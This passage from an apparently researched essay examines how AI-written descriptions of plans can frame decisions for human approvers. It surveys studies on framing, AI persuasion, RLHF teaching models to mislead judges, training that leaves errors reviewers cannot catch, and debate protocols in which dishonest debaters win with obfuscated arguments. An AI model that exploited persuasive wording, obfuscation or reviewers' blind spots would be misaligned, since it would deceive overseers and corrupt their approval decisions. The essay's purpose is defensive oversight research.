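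On the disease problem, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. So at least 17 of the 31 had answered in a way they would not defend, which Frisch calls a true framing effect. The 65% probably overstates how many had been swayed, because students answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and a move from 6 to 7 counted as a difference. But the average answer also moved towards the gamble, from 4.4 when the problem described lives saved to 6.4 when it described deaths.

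The students didn't accept that every pair was equivalent. In one problem, they estimated how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow. Most expected to play more if they had paid $300 to join a club. After comparing the versions, most still thought the payment should make a difference. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect, because the students reject the experimenter's claim that the situations are the same. Comparing the versions can't correct such an answer, as with the fans deciding whether to drive through the snow.

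Most people accept the equivalence in the disease problem once they see it. But accepting it doesn't settle which of their two answers they should give up, and Frisch asks which one reveals their true preference.

In *Evaluating framing effects*, Druckman gave some people the disease problem in terms of survival, some in terms of mortality, and some in both. The separate versions reproduced the large effect that Tversky and Kahneman had found. Druckman's main point is that the choices of people who read both versions are the best available baseline for measuring how far each wording moves people on its own.

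A two-sided description provides a baseline for measuring how much each one-sided version shifts choices. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people choose the sure programme when they read about survivors, 30% when they read about deaths, and 60% when they read both. The one-sided versions differ by 40 points, but the mortality version moves people 30 points from the baseline and the survival version only 10. An organisation that could rewrite only some of its documents would then start with those that describe deaths.

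The baseline may also be biased, because people who read both versions still read one of them first. If "200 people will be saved" comes first, readers may start collecting reasons for the sure programme before they read about the deaths, as query theory predicts. Half the readers should therefore see the survival version first and the other half the mortality version. If the two groups choose differently, neither gives a neutral baseline.

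Showing people both versions together also differs from having them answer one well after the other. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students did the second, so they had to recognise the earlier problem from memory. A reader with both descriptions on one page makes a single choice, so she can't contradict herself, and the writer can no longer influence her by using only the more favourable wording.

### What counts as complete

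The disease problem is easy to describe completely because each of the 600 people at risk either lives or dies. One sentence can account for all of them. A chart can do the same with 600 small figures, 200 in one colour and 400 in another, as long as the labels explain both colours.

The author of a real plan also chooses which population to describe. Suppose the 600 people live in a city of 60,000, and everyone else is safe. The author could write that 99.3% of residents will live and 0.7% will die under the sure programme, compared with 99% and 1% if the city does nothing. This description is accurate, gives both survival and mortality, and accounts for every resident. But it makes the programme look barely worthwhile, whereas "200 of the 600 people at risk will live and 400 will die" makes the same programme look substantial.

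A board that wants a complete description should therefore ask how many people are at risk, how many would live and die under each plan, and what would happen with no plan, not just for the second percentage. It can then write the description in either wording. If it is told only that "99.3% will live", it can work out that 0.7% will die, but it can't tell whether the plan saves 200 lives or none.

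## What changes when an AI system writes the options?

When an AI system writes a plan, the people approving it may know too little to ask the right questions about its figures. The system can also draft hundreds of descriptions in the time a person needs to write one. Researchers have begun to measure how AI-written text affects decisions, but most of their experiments with people vary the facts and arguments as well as the wording.

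### Exam questions with AI analyses

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI analyses lead people with medical knowledge into mistakes. They recruited 162 people who said they had medical training or clinical experience, and gave each about six multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Participants answered a question alone, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answer.

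Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the eight models, 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Answers that went from wrong to right | Answers that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
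| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

Each model had little more than 100 answers, so a rate of 2.4% represents two or three people, and the ranking for harm is very uncertain. The 2.81% also understates the risk to someone who already has the right answer, because more than half the answers were already wrong and couldn't get worse. Among people who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one after reading an analysis that reached the wrong answer, and 5.6% switched even when the analysis agreed with them.

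Wording may have caused some of these switches, but the experiment can't show how many. The models reached the wrong answer in 35% of trials, and readers who followed those arguments were misinformed regardless of the wording. No one read the same analysis in neutral language, and no one reconsidered the question without an analysis. Some people might have abandoned a right answer just from reconsidering.

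Cheng and colleagues asked people why they had changed their minds, and most of the explanations they could classify (58.9%) involved trusting the AI as an authority. These people were responding to the source, and might have done the same under any wording. Another participant, considering a patient who had earwax but reported hearing well, dropped a correct answer after the AI raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. This is closer to emphasis framing, since the AI's analysis gave her something new to worry about. Participants wrote their explanations after learning the correct answers, so some may have been looking for an excuse.

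### What rhetorical misalignment means

Cheng and colleagues define rhetorical misalignment as occurring when people who read an AI system's description do worse, on average, than a perfectly rational reader would with the same information. The loss is R* − R, where R* is the rational reader's average payoff and R is real readers' average payoff.

Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of working. Success is worth 10 points, failure is worth −10, and declining the treatment is worth 0. A rational reader accepts and gains 2 points on average. If an AI summary gives the 60% figure but emphasizes the failures so heavily that half of its readers decline, the average falls to 1 point, and the lost point is due to rhetorical misalignment. But if all of them would have declined without the summary, it still raised their average from 0 to 1. An AI system can therefore help people overall even if it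 is rhetorically misaligned.

This measure distinguishes good choices from merely consistent ones, which the gap between two wordings does not. However, people also make mistakes when they read neutral prose. To attribute the loss to the AI's wording, a researcher has to show that it is larger with the AI's description than with a neutral description of the same facts.

Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by giving each AI model the same list of facts to write up. In this part of the study, DeepSeek-V3.1, also an AI model, simulated two readers, one instructed to reason rationally and the other to show common biases, including framing effects. When GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude-Haiku-4.5 wrote the analysis, the two readers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote it, the biased reader was about 6 points less accurate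 than the rational one.

The small gaps for the larger models are mildly reassuring, but a model told to act biased may not make the same mistakes as people. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AI systems can lead people to worse decisions "through language use alone". Their experiment with people doesn't establish this, and they tested wording without human participants.

### How a question's wording changes AI advice

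AI systems are also susceptible to framing, so a one-sided description can influence a reader through the advice she gets from them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described the same odds in different ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, and asked whether the person in the scenario should go ahead.

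The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. They rarely switched between yes and no (0.63%). Most often, a model was uncertain when it read about success and said no when it read about failure. When the researchers asked three of the models an identical question several times, the answers differed only about 7% of the time, so most of the effect was not random variation.

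Three human raters then compared 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording the model had received. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the advice as presenting more risk when the question mentioned failure (3.51) than when it mentioned success (3.24). They also rated it as more directive (3.55 against 3.23), but saw no clear difference in how certain it sounded. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Because they judged the text and didn't make the decisions themselves, we don't know whether differences of about 0.3 points would change what anyone does.

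When someone pastes a plan's own summary into a chatbot and asks for a second opinion, the chatbot may pass on the summary's frame. In a test with three models, stating both probabilities cut the share of recommendations that changed with the wording from 34.2% to 6.7%, while an instruction to look past the wording cut it only to 22.8%. In experiments on people, complete descriptions have also worked better than general instructions to reflect.

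An AI system can also introduce a frame that the source didn't have. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews. 21.86% of the summaries were more positive, more negative or more neutral than the original, and most of these changes were to or from neutral. The models were small or old even by 2025 standards, and another AI model classified the tone. Nobody made a decision after reading the summaries, so the study doesn't show how much the changes in tone matter.

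### Persuasion with new arguments

The strongest evidence that AI systems can change people's minds is about arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

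The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage probably came from how much they could write, which was about 294 words per message compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

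Someone who changes her mind because she has heard a new argument hasn't violated description invariance, so these results don't measure framing. But they show a limit to what resistance to framing could achieve. A reader immune to wording could still approve a bad plan because of 37 plausible claims, some of them false. Framing and argument can also overlap, since a system that chooses which 37 claims to make is also choosing what to emphasise.

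The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This decline matters less for a board's approval than for an election campaign, because a board often votes soon after reading the proposal, when the effect is likely to be near its strongest.

### Choosing among many wordings

In a framing experiment, the researcher writes two wordings in advance and assigns them at random. But AI developers often train systems on people's approval, which makes the kinds of responses people approved of more likely. If people approve of some descriptions of a plan more than others, such a system can learn to use those descriptions more often without anyone intending it.

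Suppose an AI system can describe a plan in many accurate ways, and the approval rate varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the descriptions are within 5 points of the average. The most approved of 100 descriptions will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above the average. If half of readers would approve the plan under an average description, about 62.5% would approve it under that one. The table also shows what happens if training makes readers half as sensitive to every wording.

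| Descriptions tried | Gain with ordinary readers | Gain with readers half as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points |

The training helps a lot, although trained readers can still be influenced. Under the same assumptions, a system would have to try more than two million descriptions to regain the full 12.5 points.

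The training would help even more if the system had little data. If it showed each of the 100 descriptions to 100 people and kept the one with the highest approval rate, luck alone would move each rate by about 5 points, so the winner would often not be the best description. Its true advantage would average about 8.9 points with ordinary readers and 2.8 with trained ones, because training shrinks the differences between descriptions but not the effect of luck.

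Real training probably wouldn't work so evenly, though. A course might teach readers to convert every survival rate into a death rate but not protect them from a misleading choice of population, such as a whole city when only 600 people are at risk. If training made readers immune to half of the 100 descriptions and left the other half as effective as before, a system that knew the approval rates could use the best of the remaining 50, and the gain would fall only from 12.5 points to about 11.2. Experiments with two fixed wordings can't reveal this problem, because the wording never adapts to what readers have learned.

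Selection also makes the author's choice of words less useful as a clue to the treatment's merits. If a system mentions survival because that phrasing won approval in the past, a patient can infer only what earlier readers preferred from that choice.

The closest real test produced much smaller gains. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn of a conversation, an AI system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points for open-source models but only about 0.63 points for leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were more alike. The replies differed in content as well as wording, so these gains can't be attributed to framing.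 The study's methods for making AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Which mistakes get through

Selection for approval also affects which errors a reviewer sees. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to make more powerful systems safe and people review the results. They argue that the reviews could be badly misleading even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Training discourages the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, so the errors that remain are mostly the kinds reviewers are worst at catching.

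In an invented example, 90 of 1,000 plans have an obvious flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 have a subtle flaw, which they catch 10% of the time. Each round of training removes the flaws that reviewers caught and leaves the others.

| | Flawed plans | Caught | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 82 (82%) | 18 |
| After one round | 18 | 9 (50%) | 9 |
| After two rounds | 9 | 1.6 (18%) | 7.4 |

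The plans improve, and reviewers approve fewer bad ones. But after two rounds, reviewers find fewer than two flaws per 1,000 plans and may conclude that almost nothing is wrong, when they are missing more than four times as many as they find. The outcome would be worse if training also introduced new subtle flaws because those flaws made plans more appealing. The same reasoning applies to wording, since reviewers reject descriptions that sound slanted and miss the slanted ones that sound neutral.

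Bowkis and colleagues expect that selecting and training human judges is "likely to be insufficient", because human judgement has limits that training can't remove. They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, and how much it matters depends on how often reviewers approve false claims or reject true ones.

### The case for AI help

People make plenty of mistakes without AI. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, about ten answers improved for every one that got worse when GPT-5.1 wrote the analysis. A hospital that banned such analyses because of how they might be worded would probably cause more errors than it prevented.

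Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. This doesn't always reward misleading people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made AI systems better at convincing people that the systems' answers were right, but no better at the tasks. However, the people judging the answers had only a few minutes for each.

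In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original experiment's code. In one task, the AI system answered questions about a story, but the software usually cut off the part it needed. The model that scored its answers was not given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When they corrected these faults and used a newer AI model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the experiments, without its human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

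The faulty version may be more relevant here, because a scorer who can't see the story is much like a person approving a plan she can't check. But when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-text faults and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the system still didn't show the original pattern of higher scores with lower accuracy. So an uninformed judge doesn't guarantee that training will produce misleading answers.

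Developers could also train systems to present options fairly. For exam questions, they could reward a system when readers of its analysis choose the right answer. A plan for flood defences has no known right answer on the day of the vote, but developers could still use data on approval. The records that identify the description 12.5 points above the average also identify descriptions close to the average, and developers could reward the system for using one of those instead. This would stop it from exploiting the most persuasive wording, although a description close to the average could itself be slanted if most of the drafts lean the same way.

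## Can people approving plans they cannot check be protected from presentation?

Even if a developer trained an AI system to describe its plans fairly, the people approving them would struggle to confirm that the descriptions were fair. In an invented example, a system proposes screening 10,000 people for a heart defect and operating on those who have it. According to its summary, the programme will cut deaths from the defect by 60%. A cardiologist with access to the data could work out that 50 of the 10,000 would die of the defect within five years without the programme, that 20 would still die of it with the programme, and that surgery would kill another 10. Deaths from the defect and surgery combined would fall from 50 to 30, or by 40%. The 60% figure is accurate, but a board member who can't check the data has no reason to suspect that it leaves out deaths from surgery.

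*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five weak points in human supervision of AI. Two of them are that people's judgement is biased and depends on context, and that people can't verify work beyond their expertise. The second of these makes the first worse when someone approves a plan, because the less she can verify, the more she has to rely on the plan's description.

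### Judges who know less than the debaters

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than the truth and that honesty therefore becomes the winning strategy. A judge can often follow an argument she would never have thought of. For example, if one system pointed out that the 60% leaves out deaths from surgery, the board member would understand at once.

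Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that this protection depends on the judge. They describe debate between AI systems as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to change her mind could reach better answers than she would alone, while one who accepts whatever suits her bias would teach the systems to exploit it. They suspect that debate works only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, but they call this an intuition and don't know whether most people are above it.

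"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed testing debate with people as the two debaters and the judge, because the AI systems of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language. In an informal trial on a computer science question, a lay judge sided with the dishonest debater because she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

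Irving and Askell also hoped to find or train "superjudges", similar to Tetlock's superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. They note that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or two. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. Researchers can train judges only on questions with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions nobody can answer yet. The training would have to carry over from one to the other, and training against bias has rarely carried over to new kinds of question.

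### Checking an AI system that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They answered, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

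| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| The AI system alone | 75% |
| People who talked to it | 69% |
| People who talked to it and read arguments for both answers | 73% |

People who talked to the system did worse than they would have by accepting its answers (p = 0.003). Those who also read both arguments were not clearly worse than the system, but their advantage over those who only talked to it could easily be due to chance.

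The extended version of the article, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that, on questions the system had got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than people who didn't (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison. Those who read both arguments gave worse probability estimates overall, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. They also moved less towards the system's answer after talking to it, with no clear sign that they did so mainly when it was wrong. The arguments may therefore have made them more sceptical of everything, like the imaginary managers who learned to distrust good news.

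General scepticism becomes less useful as systems improve. Suppose it raises people's accuracy by 15 points when the system is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the system is right. Their overall accuracy then rises by about 2 points if the system is right 75% of the time, but falls by about 1 point if it is right 95% of the time. A board might still accept lower accuracy if approving a bad plan does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

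Some people did catch the system's errors. Each person had one question that the system had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the system gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people got contradictory statements from it, pieced the answer together from its replies to several questions, or both.

In the main study, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The research questions made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

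After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence in a field the reader doesn't know, because she may not recognise one. A board member who looked up the heart defect would find plenty of articles confirming that surgery treats it, and none of them would mention the ten missing deaths.

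Both models date from 2023, and today's systems are more knowledgeable and write more persuasively. The studies tested confirmation bias rather than framing. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tried only simple methods and did not include a debate over several rounds.

### Newer debate experiments

More recent evidence on such debates is better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with the wrong general belief about the topic.

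| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Questioned a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and made people more confident but not more accurate. Group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. The voting figures come from a reanalysis of the other groups' answers.

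The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so its final score of 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points and may be little better than guessing. Its 9-point lead over people who had a single adviser has a margin of error of about 15 points. The result is encouraging for debate, but it is far from proof that people can supervise a system that knows much more than they do.

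Confidence was also more informative here than in the freelancers' research. When judges were at least 85% sure after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An organisation could restrict approval to plans its reviewers were very sure about, but it would then have to delay or reject most plans.

The debaters in these experiments had been assigned a side and had no practice at beating human judges. Irving and Askell warned that honest debaters may beat beginners but lose to opponents who have learned what works on judges. In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with non-expert judges, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's human experiments showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous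 language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

"Obfuscated arguments" are a particular threat to complicated plans. A debater might divide a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Her opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge has no reason to believe him. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that natural ways of splitting a debate into smaller questions run into this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a format designed to avoid it, but AISI lists the format as untested in its agenda and asks researchers to try it with people.

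### A debate that allows for human error

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way for debate to tolerate mistakes that judges make consistently. Asking more people doesn't correct for a misleading sentence that pushes everyone the same way, because only random mistakes tend to cancel out.

In this kind of debate, one AI system proposes a claim and another opposes it. They break the dispute down into questions small enough for people to answer. The protocol then works as follows:

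1. The designers assume that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%, but don't know which ones.
2. The opponent chooses a rule for which answers to reject. The rule may cover no more than 1% of questions.
3. When the debate reaches a question covered by the rule, the opponent can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.
4. The proposer wins only if its claim survives these replacements.

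Suppose the proposer claims that the screening programme would save lives, and its only evidence is a set of hospital records. If questions about such records make up 0.4% of all questions, the opponent can overwrite every answer about them and win. But suppose foreign trials and insurance data also support the claim independently, and questions about each make up another 0.4%. The opponent can overwrite only 1% of answers, which covers two of the three sources, so the proposer can win with the third. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that holds no matter which 1% of answers are wrong.

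An argument that worked only because people misread one kind of sentence would fail, as long as such sentences were rare enough. An opponent wouldn't have to convince the judges that the wording had misled them.

A full list of rejected questions would be too long to write. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the opponent before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The designers could test the copy on a sample of other questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to anticipate a great deal, and Irving is unsure how to fix this.

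It also matters which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong about 1% of everyday questions but half of those raised by debaters trained to win. If the opponent could overwrite only 1% of the questions in the debate, most of the errors would remain. If the limit applied to everyday questions, every question about one heart defect might fit within it, so the opponent could defeat even a true claim about the programme.

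The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure the share of wrong answers without known right answers to compare them with. Irving replied that for some questions, larger and more expert teams with more time can provide better answers. Failing that, designers could raise the share until debate stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

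Dai's objection seems right for the cases that matter most here. If specialists overturned 2% of lay judges' answers, designers would know about those errors, but not about errors the specialists shared. Irving's fallback gives as much protection as the work allows, but designers still wouldn't know whether that is enough. The protocol is still a theoretical proposal, so a board can't yet use it to decide how much to trust its own judgement.

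### Taking one plan through a procedure

A board could use simpler safeguards now. For example, before reading the screening proposal, it could decide to count deaths from all causes among all 10,000 people over five years, and to approve the programme only if it prevents at least 15. The 60% figure covers only deaths from the defect, so the board couldn't use it to judge whether the programme meets that threshold.

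The board then requires the system to state all the outcomes with and without the programme. Without it, 9,950 people live and 50 die. With it, 9,970 live and 30 die, 20 from the defect and 10 from surgery. The programme reduces total deaths by 20 and passes.

A second AI system restates the proposal from the underlying data without seeing the summary. It reports that surgeons would operate on 400 people, of whom 10, or 2.5%, would die in surgery. Another system then argues against the plan. It points out that the 2.5% comes from a specialist hospital, and claims that at local hospitals 6.25% of such patients die. At that rate, surgery would kill 25 people instead of 10. Total deaths would be 45, so the programme would prevent only five and fail the board's test.

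The board members know nothing about heart surgery, so they couldn't make that judgement themselves. The opposing case gives them a fact they can check instead, by asking the local hospitals for their records.

Finally, five of the ten reviewers read the proposal worded in terms of survivors, and the other five read it worded in terms of deaths. If four of the first group and two of the second approve it, the gap is 40 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 55 because there are so few reviewers. The board would need about 390 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. It could instead combine its results over 78 plans, but repeated judgements from the same ten people provide less information than judgements from hundreds of different people, and the board would learn only about the average plan. For this plan, splitting the reviewers mainly limits the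 author's influence.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Untested | No trial against framing effects |
| All outcomes stated | Tested on people | Reduced DeKay's framing gap from 24 points to 10 |
| Restatement by a second system | Tested elsewhere | Trials on AI systems, without human decisions |
| Opposing case | Tested elsewhere | Improved people's answers to factual questions, but not tested on framing |
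| Reviewers split between descriptions | Tested on people | Yaniv's mixed groups showed no framing effect |
| All five together | Untested | None |

The restatement may be the weakest of these steps, because framing can influence the second system too, as it influenced the models Zhang and colleagues tested. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models thousands of decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. Reframing changed 28.6% of the decisions on average. Paraphrases with no intended frame changed about 18% in the same tests, so much of this was general instability. Versions that emphasised particular values had the largest effects, changing between 36% and 47% of decisions, depending on the model.

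Some of those versions may have changed more than the description. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which many readers would take as a different claim about the post. The main tests also used small models (7 or 8 billion parameters), though Hwang and colleagues found similar patterns in larger and commercial ones. Simple instructions meant to make the models more objective didn't help, and in some cases made them more sensitive to framing.

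*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) reports better results from a more specific instruction. Models answered questions about social stereotypes, worded positively or negatively, such as who is more rational or who is more emotional. They were then told to consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise their first response. On one set of questions, this reduced the difference in bias between the two wordings by 92%. The result concerns answers about stereotypes, so it doesn't show that the models' restatements of a plan would help a human reader.

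A board should therefore give the restating system the data and a fixed list of outcomes to report, but withhold the author's prose. It should also choose the opposing system carefully. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) found that models argue better for positions they already favour, so a system that would have recommended the plan itself may write a weak case against it. A weak case could be a useful sign that the plan is good, or it could mean that both systems made the same mistake.

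### Could such a procedure be enough?

There is reason for optimism because the board only has to check whether a screening programme that looks good under one description still looks good under others, which is much easier than designing one. If another step halved the 10-point gap that remained with complete descriptions, about 5 points would be left. This is a rough guide to what is possible, since the steps may overlap. None of the steps depends on reviewers noticing the frame without help.

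People also approve human experts' plans that they can't check, and patients benefit from surgery they don't understand. A procedure that made approving AI-written plans as reliable as approving experts' plans could be worth having, even if some framing effect remained. Voudouris and colleagues point out that this comparison is imperfect because social norms and institutions constrain human experts but not AI systems. For example, a surgeon who hides deaths may lose her licence.

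The pessimistic case is that the procedure addresses how a plan describes the facts, while the bigger problem for a reviewer who can't check the facts is that they may be false. If both systems took a false death rate from the same database, the complete description, the restatement and the opposing case would all repeat it. The freelancers' experience suggests that reviewers would then be more confident in the plan than if they had read only the summary. An author selected for winning approval could also learn which omissions get through all five steps, just as it could learn which wordings people prefer.

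Much therefore depends on whether the reviewers can check anything for themselves. Irving and Askell give the example of two debaters arguing about the result of a coin toss that only they have seen. No format could help the judge, because she has nothing to test either claim against. But the board could ask local hospitals for their records, and the procedure was useful because it identified which records to ask for. If the disagreement had been about a new drug's effects on the body over 30 years, the same five steps might have produced only a balanced, complete and clearly worded set of guesses.

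Irving and Askell suggest that people who can't resolve a disagreement can usually delay and gather more evidence, and they hope this is safe even if it isn't ideal. Delay suits a plan that could be catastrophic better than it suits the screening programme, where postponing for good would mean 20 more deaths for every 10,000 people if the original figures were right. A system that described every plan's risks more vividly than the risks of doing nothing could also lead a cautious board to delay far too often.
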